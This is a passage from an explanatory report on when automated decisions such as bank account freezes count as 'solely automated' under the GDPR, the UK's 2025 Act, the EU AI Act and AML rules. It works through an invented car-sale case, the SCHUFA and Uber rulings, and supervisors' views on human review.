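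Reversing the whole batch also cancels some decisions that were right. If e is the share of wrong decisions, L the harm of leaving a wrong one in place and C the cost of cancelling a right one, the agency does more good than harm by reversing them all when:

e × L > (1 − e) × C

With an error rate of 85%, reversing all of MiDAS's fully automatic findings is better than leaving them all in place, unless cancelling a correct finding does more than 5.7 times as much harm as leaving an innocent person accused. The error rate for the cases that investigators saw was 44%, so reversing all of those is better only if cancelling a correct finding does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as leaving an innocent person accused. Checking those cases one by one was therefore easier to justify, provided that nobody had to pay while they waited.

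The government doesn't need this calculation if the decisions had no legal basis. Some Robodebt recipients had been overpaid, as Ms C had, but an average alone couldn't lawfully establish by how much. The government was right to cancel the debts based on averages without first asking each person to prove their income.

Batch reversal is riskier when the agency or bank can't undo it. Suppose a software fault makes a bank freeze 5,000 accounts, of which 4,900 belong to honest customers. Unfreezing them all would quickly help the 4,900, but the other 100 customers might empty their accounts within minutes. The bank could instead let every customer withdraw enough each day for food and rent while staff check the accounts, starting with customers who say they have an urgent bill.

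## What laws and supervisors count as human involvement

A bank might freeze an account first and have someone check the freeze afterwards. Whether the law allows this depends partly on whether the later check counts as human involvement.

Suppose a man sells his car, and €9,000 arrives at ten on Tuesday morning from somebody who has never paid him before. The bank's software scores his account 92 and immediately blocks all payments from it. At three on Wednesday afternoon an analyst opens the file, phones him, reads the sale contract and lifts the block. He has gone 29 hours without the account, and his rent payment has failed. (The case is invented.)

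The case involves two decisions. Software started the block, and the analyst ended it. She reviewed the first 29 hours of the block only after they had passed, but she decided whether he could use the account on Thursday. Several of the rules below treat the two decisions differently.

### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

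Three exceptions allow an organisation to fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the CJEU made it harder for an organisation to have an employee sign everything its software produces and then argue that none of its decisions is "solely" automated.

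### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) concerned a woman, known as OQ, whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but said the weight of each factor was a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

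The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. The CJEU took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The court considered this broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
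2. **The decision must be solely automated.** SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data, and nobody disputed that this was automated profiling.
3. **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would have made no decision. The lender couldn't explain it either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

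The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one, because that law regulates the use of credit scores and not their calculation.

### What a later signature changes

Under this ruling, a loan officer's signature on a refusal doesn't cancel the earlier automated decision. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a lender's cut-off and its officers refuse 985 of them because of the score. The score has decided nearly all those cases. If the officers weigh other evidence and refuse only 600, the score looks more like one input among several. The CJEU didn't set a percentage of refusals above which a score counts as the decision.

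Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one lender and only as information at another. High agreement with the score doesn't by itself establish which it is, so a court would have to find out what the officers relied on.

How the ruling applies is less certain when the same bank calculates the score and acts on it. The bank knows how its own software works, so part of the gap that worried the court disappears. But a bank could still avoid Article 22 if it could call its scoring a preparatory step, and courts seem unlikely to accept that argument from a bank after rejecting it from SCHUFA. The judgment also partly addresses the problem Binns and Veale raised in 2021, that an early automated stage can settle a case before anyone sees it.

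### Uber's automatic suspensions

The closest real case to the blocked account involves Uber drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It worked with its French counterpart, the CNIL, which had received the original complaint. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. It deactivated a driver's account when it detected possible fraud or a rating that was too low.

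Uber temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that even these temporary blocks counted as automated decisions, because no person took part and a blocked driver couldn't earn money through the platform. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Uber has stopped the practice, according to the authority, and has appealed against the fine.

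Uber used human review as a defence in an earlier case. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected this defence because it found that the reviews were only symbolic.

Tuesday's block looks much like one of Uber's temporary deactivations, since it was automatic, rested on a suspicion, and cut somebody off from his money. But the bank's analyst reviewed the case the next day, whereas the CNIL describes a complete absence of human intervention at Uber. The analyst's review came too late to be part of the decision to start the block, and Verdier's word "first" suggests that the Dutch authority would agree.

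The bank's better argument is that the block wasn't significant enough. A man with a second account might barely notice 29 hours without the first, and holding one payment for an hour would rarely count as significant. The argument is weak if the software blocked his only account and he couldn't buy food or pay rent.

The bank would then need an exception. The GDPR's preamble mentions that the law may authorise fraud monitoring, so the bank could look for a law that does so with suitable safeguards. It could also argue that it has to block suspicious accounts to perform its contract with customers, but it might struggle to justify blocking the whole account when it could have held only the €9,000.

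If an exception does apply, the analyst's review on Wednesday can serve as a legal safeguard by providing the human intervention the customer is entitled to. She needs to hear his side, which she did by phoning him, and to have the power to lift the block. Tuesday's block remains an automated decision even after her review.

### Explaining the score

A customer who wants to contest a score needs to know roughly what produced it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, a phrase the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it.

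The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The company could instead tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. It can't simply refuse, as SCHUFA did with OQ. In November 2025, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, PPC Land reports.

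The bank might tell the man with the car that a first payment of €9,000 from an unknown sender added 50 points, and that a payment of €2,000 would have left him below the cut-off. He could then see that the sale contract was the document to send. The same explanation would teach a fraudster to keep payments small, so a bank could reasonably ask an authority or court to let it withhold exact cut-offs, but a general description of what raised the score gives away much less.

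### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, the text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also make clear that an organisation can decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision. As of August 2026 the change to Article 22 was still a proposal, although a companion amendment to the EU's AI Act had become law.

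The change would make the contract exception easier to use, because the bank would no longer face the objection that an employee could have examined the account before the block. The bank would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract. The customer would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome, so the analyst's review would matter as much as before.

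### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

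EU law bans significant automated decisions, with exceptions, whereas British law now generally permits them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

A fraud team could overlook a further restriction, which concerns the legal ground that any organisation needs for using personal data. The 2025 Act added a ground called recognised legitimate interests, which covers detecting and preventing crime and doesn't require the organisation to weigh its own interests against the customer's. But an organisation can't rely on this ground for a significant decision made by software alone. A bank that wants to block accounts automatically therefore needs another ground, such as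 ordinary legitimate interests, which does require that weighing.

In Britain, the Tuesday block would still be solely automated, because the analyst had no part in the decision. But the bank wouldn't need a contract, a specific law or the customer's consent to justify the block. If the bank chose the right legal ground, told the customer what had happened and let him challenge the decision, the Wednesday review could count as the human intervention the law requires.

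The Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can specify in regulations which cases qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, has long advised in its AI guidance that reviewers should actively check a system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. Reviewers should also consider other relevant factors, and they need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. AI Tech Connect reports that the ICO announced plans for a statutory code on AI around June 2026, so firms can expect more detail.

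The analyst who read the sale contract would easily meet the ICO's standard for human involvement, but an analyst who could only confirm that the score was 92 would not.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act differs in that most of its rules on human oversight concern how companies design and staff a system, not how they decide a particular case. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and interrupt the system.

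Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every output. Someone "on the loop", in Baum and Laux's terms, is usually enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

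The companion amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, doesn't cover all AI in financial compliance, though trade articles often describe all of it as high-risk. One category covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". No category covers a bank's monitoring of its customers for money laundering, so the fraud exception isn't needed to exclude it.

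| Use of AI | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person who applies for a loan | Yes |
| Scoring payments for fraud | No, expressly excepted |
| Scoring or closing a bank's money-laundering alerts | Not listed |
| Checking customers against sanctions lists | Not listed |
| Confirming that a new customer's face matches her passport | No, identity verification is excluded |
| Deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits | Yes |
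| Evaluating the performance of the bank's analysts | Yes |

Whether the fraud exception applies depends on the system's intended purpose. If the bank used the score of 92 both to block the man's account and to refuse him an overdraft, the exception wouldn't cover the refusal. Software that only carries out rules written by people may fall outside the Act, since the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover it.

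Article 14 therefore wouldn't apply to the blocked account, even after December 2027. If it did, the analyst's power to reverse the block would count in the bank's favour, but the article sets no deadline for using that power. The bank would have to show that reviewing the block a day later was proportionate to the risk for customers who can't reach their money.

Oddly, the list also classes bank software as high-risk if it rates how quickly analysts close alerts, but not if it closes the alerts without them.

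### Decisions under the new anti-money-laundering rules

The EU has a separate rule for banks and other firms that must guard against money laundering. It is Article 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows these firms to adopt decisions that come from automated processes or AI, subject to conditions. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision":

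| Decision | Does Article 76 require human intervention? |
|---|---|
| Accepting or refusing a new customer | Yes |
| Ending the relationship with a customer | Yes |
| Carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction for a non-customer | Yes |
| Increasing or reducing the checks on a customer | Yes |
| Holding one payment by an existing customer | Not named |
| Closing an alert | Not named |
| Deciding whether to report a suspicion | Not named |

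The rule covers favourable decisions as well as refusals. Software alone can't accept a new customer or move one to lighter checks, which is sensible because a launderer would benefit from either. But the rule doesn't cover alerts that software closes. A system like Bank of America's Event Processor could close an alert without human review and still comply with this part of Article 76, though the bank might breach its duty to report suspicious activity.

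It seems a stretch to treat each closed alert as a decision to "maintain" the customer relationship, as the article puts it. A bank would then need a person to be involved in closing every alert, and legislators who wanted that would probably have said so.

Article 76 also limits automated decisions to data that firms obtain through their customer checks, which include monitoring transactions. Customers may ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities. This exception means firms don't have to reveal that they have reported someone.

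A one-day block doesn't clearly fall under Article 76, because it interrupts the relationship with the customer without ending it. If the block had no end date, however, the customer would in practice have lost his bank, and the bank would need a person to make that decision. It would also need a person to decide whether the score of 92 should move him to a stricter level of checks, which a bank's software could easily do automatically when it blocks the account.

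The article doesn't say whether the person must act before such a decision takes effect. A bank could argue that a review on Wednesday is soon enough, because the analyst can restore the lighter checks. But the stated purpose suggests that the review should come first, since nobody can ensure the accuracy of a decision that has already been wrong for a day. Until a court or supervisor settles this, the bank would be safer having the software propose the stricter checks and a person confirm them.

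Article 76 may also bring the bank within the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for automated decisions authorised by law, because it expressly permits such decisions and sets safeguards.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

None of these laws explains in detail how an organisation should run a review. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gave practical advice in its 2025 paper but stressed that it was not interpreting the law. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person is actively involved in a way that improves the system's decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. Review by an attentive analyst who has no power to lift a block would not be effective in this sense.

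The paper warns organisations not to assume that the people involved have real authority. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied.

It also warns against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to a person. Software may not detect that a case is unusual, or may have no way to pass it on. In the car sale, for example, the software treated the case as clear because the score of 92 was high, although one question to the customer would have resolved it.

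In 2026 the EDPS followed the paper with a checklist. According to DLA Piper, it covers whether an organisation has trained its reviewers, logs their decisions, investigates the causes of failures and offers appeals. It also covers whether operators may override, suspend or disregard the system's output. The checklist is addressed to EU institutions, so a bank can use it but doesn't have to.

The laws above mostly leave open who at a bank may suspend a rule in the software. Suppose the analyst finds on Wednesday that the software has blocked 60 other people who had just sold a car. She can lift the blocks one at a time, but the software will block more people on Thursday unless she, or someone she can reach quickly, is allowed to switch off the rule.

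### Supervisors who doubt the human in the loop

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, had warned that human oversight of individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, which produces text and other content. They said firms should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process.

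Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that industry participants also thought existing control concepts were under strain as generative AI and AI agents moved into core processes. Firms have an interest in saying so, since reviewers cost money, but the arithmetic supports them. If an AI agent writes 20,000 alert summaries a day and a proper check takes six minutes, the bank needs 250 reviewers working eight-hour days. With only 25, it can check a sample properly or have reviewers click through the summaries without properly checking most of them.

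Someone who reviews only outputs also can't find gaps like TD Bank's unmonitored payments, but a manager responsible for the whole process would have a reason to ask which payments it covers. As Green argues, a reviewer at the end of the process can also make a poor system look acceptable.

One reason to keep individual review is that it helps customers who are blocked by mistake. A manager who knows that 1% of blocks are mistaken may reasonably consider the process a success, but the man who sold his car still needs somebody to read his contract. European and British law entitle him to human intervention if the block was a significant automated decision, and making a manager responsible for the process doesn't satisfy that right.

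The manager also depends on individual reviews for information, because the 1% figure can only come from people who examined particular cases.

The two kinds of control can work together, as the FSB's proposals assume. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, suggests that humans approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. For other uses it lists periodic intervention, guardrails set in advance, stop switches, and appeals for customers. It also recommends that firms reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigate when they consistently approve what an AI agent recommends. Firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

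The FSB published its final practices in October, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) covers them. The June report describes the practices as a menu, not an international standard, so they don't replace any of the legal duties above.

For the blocked account, the bank could make its head of fraud accountable for how many honest customers the software blocks and how long they wait. If it wrongly blocks 150 people a week for an average of 29 hours, reviewing each case within two hours would reduce their total time without accounts by 4,050 hours a week. The analyst can't make this change herself because the head of fraud controls the staffing and the cut-off. But the head of fraud will still need her, or someone like her, to phone each customer.
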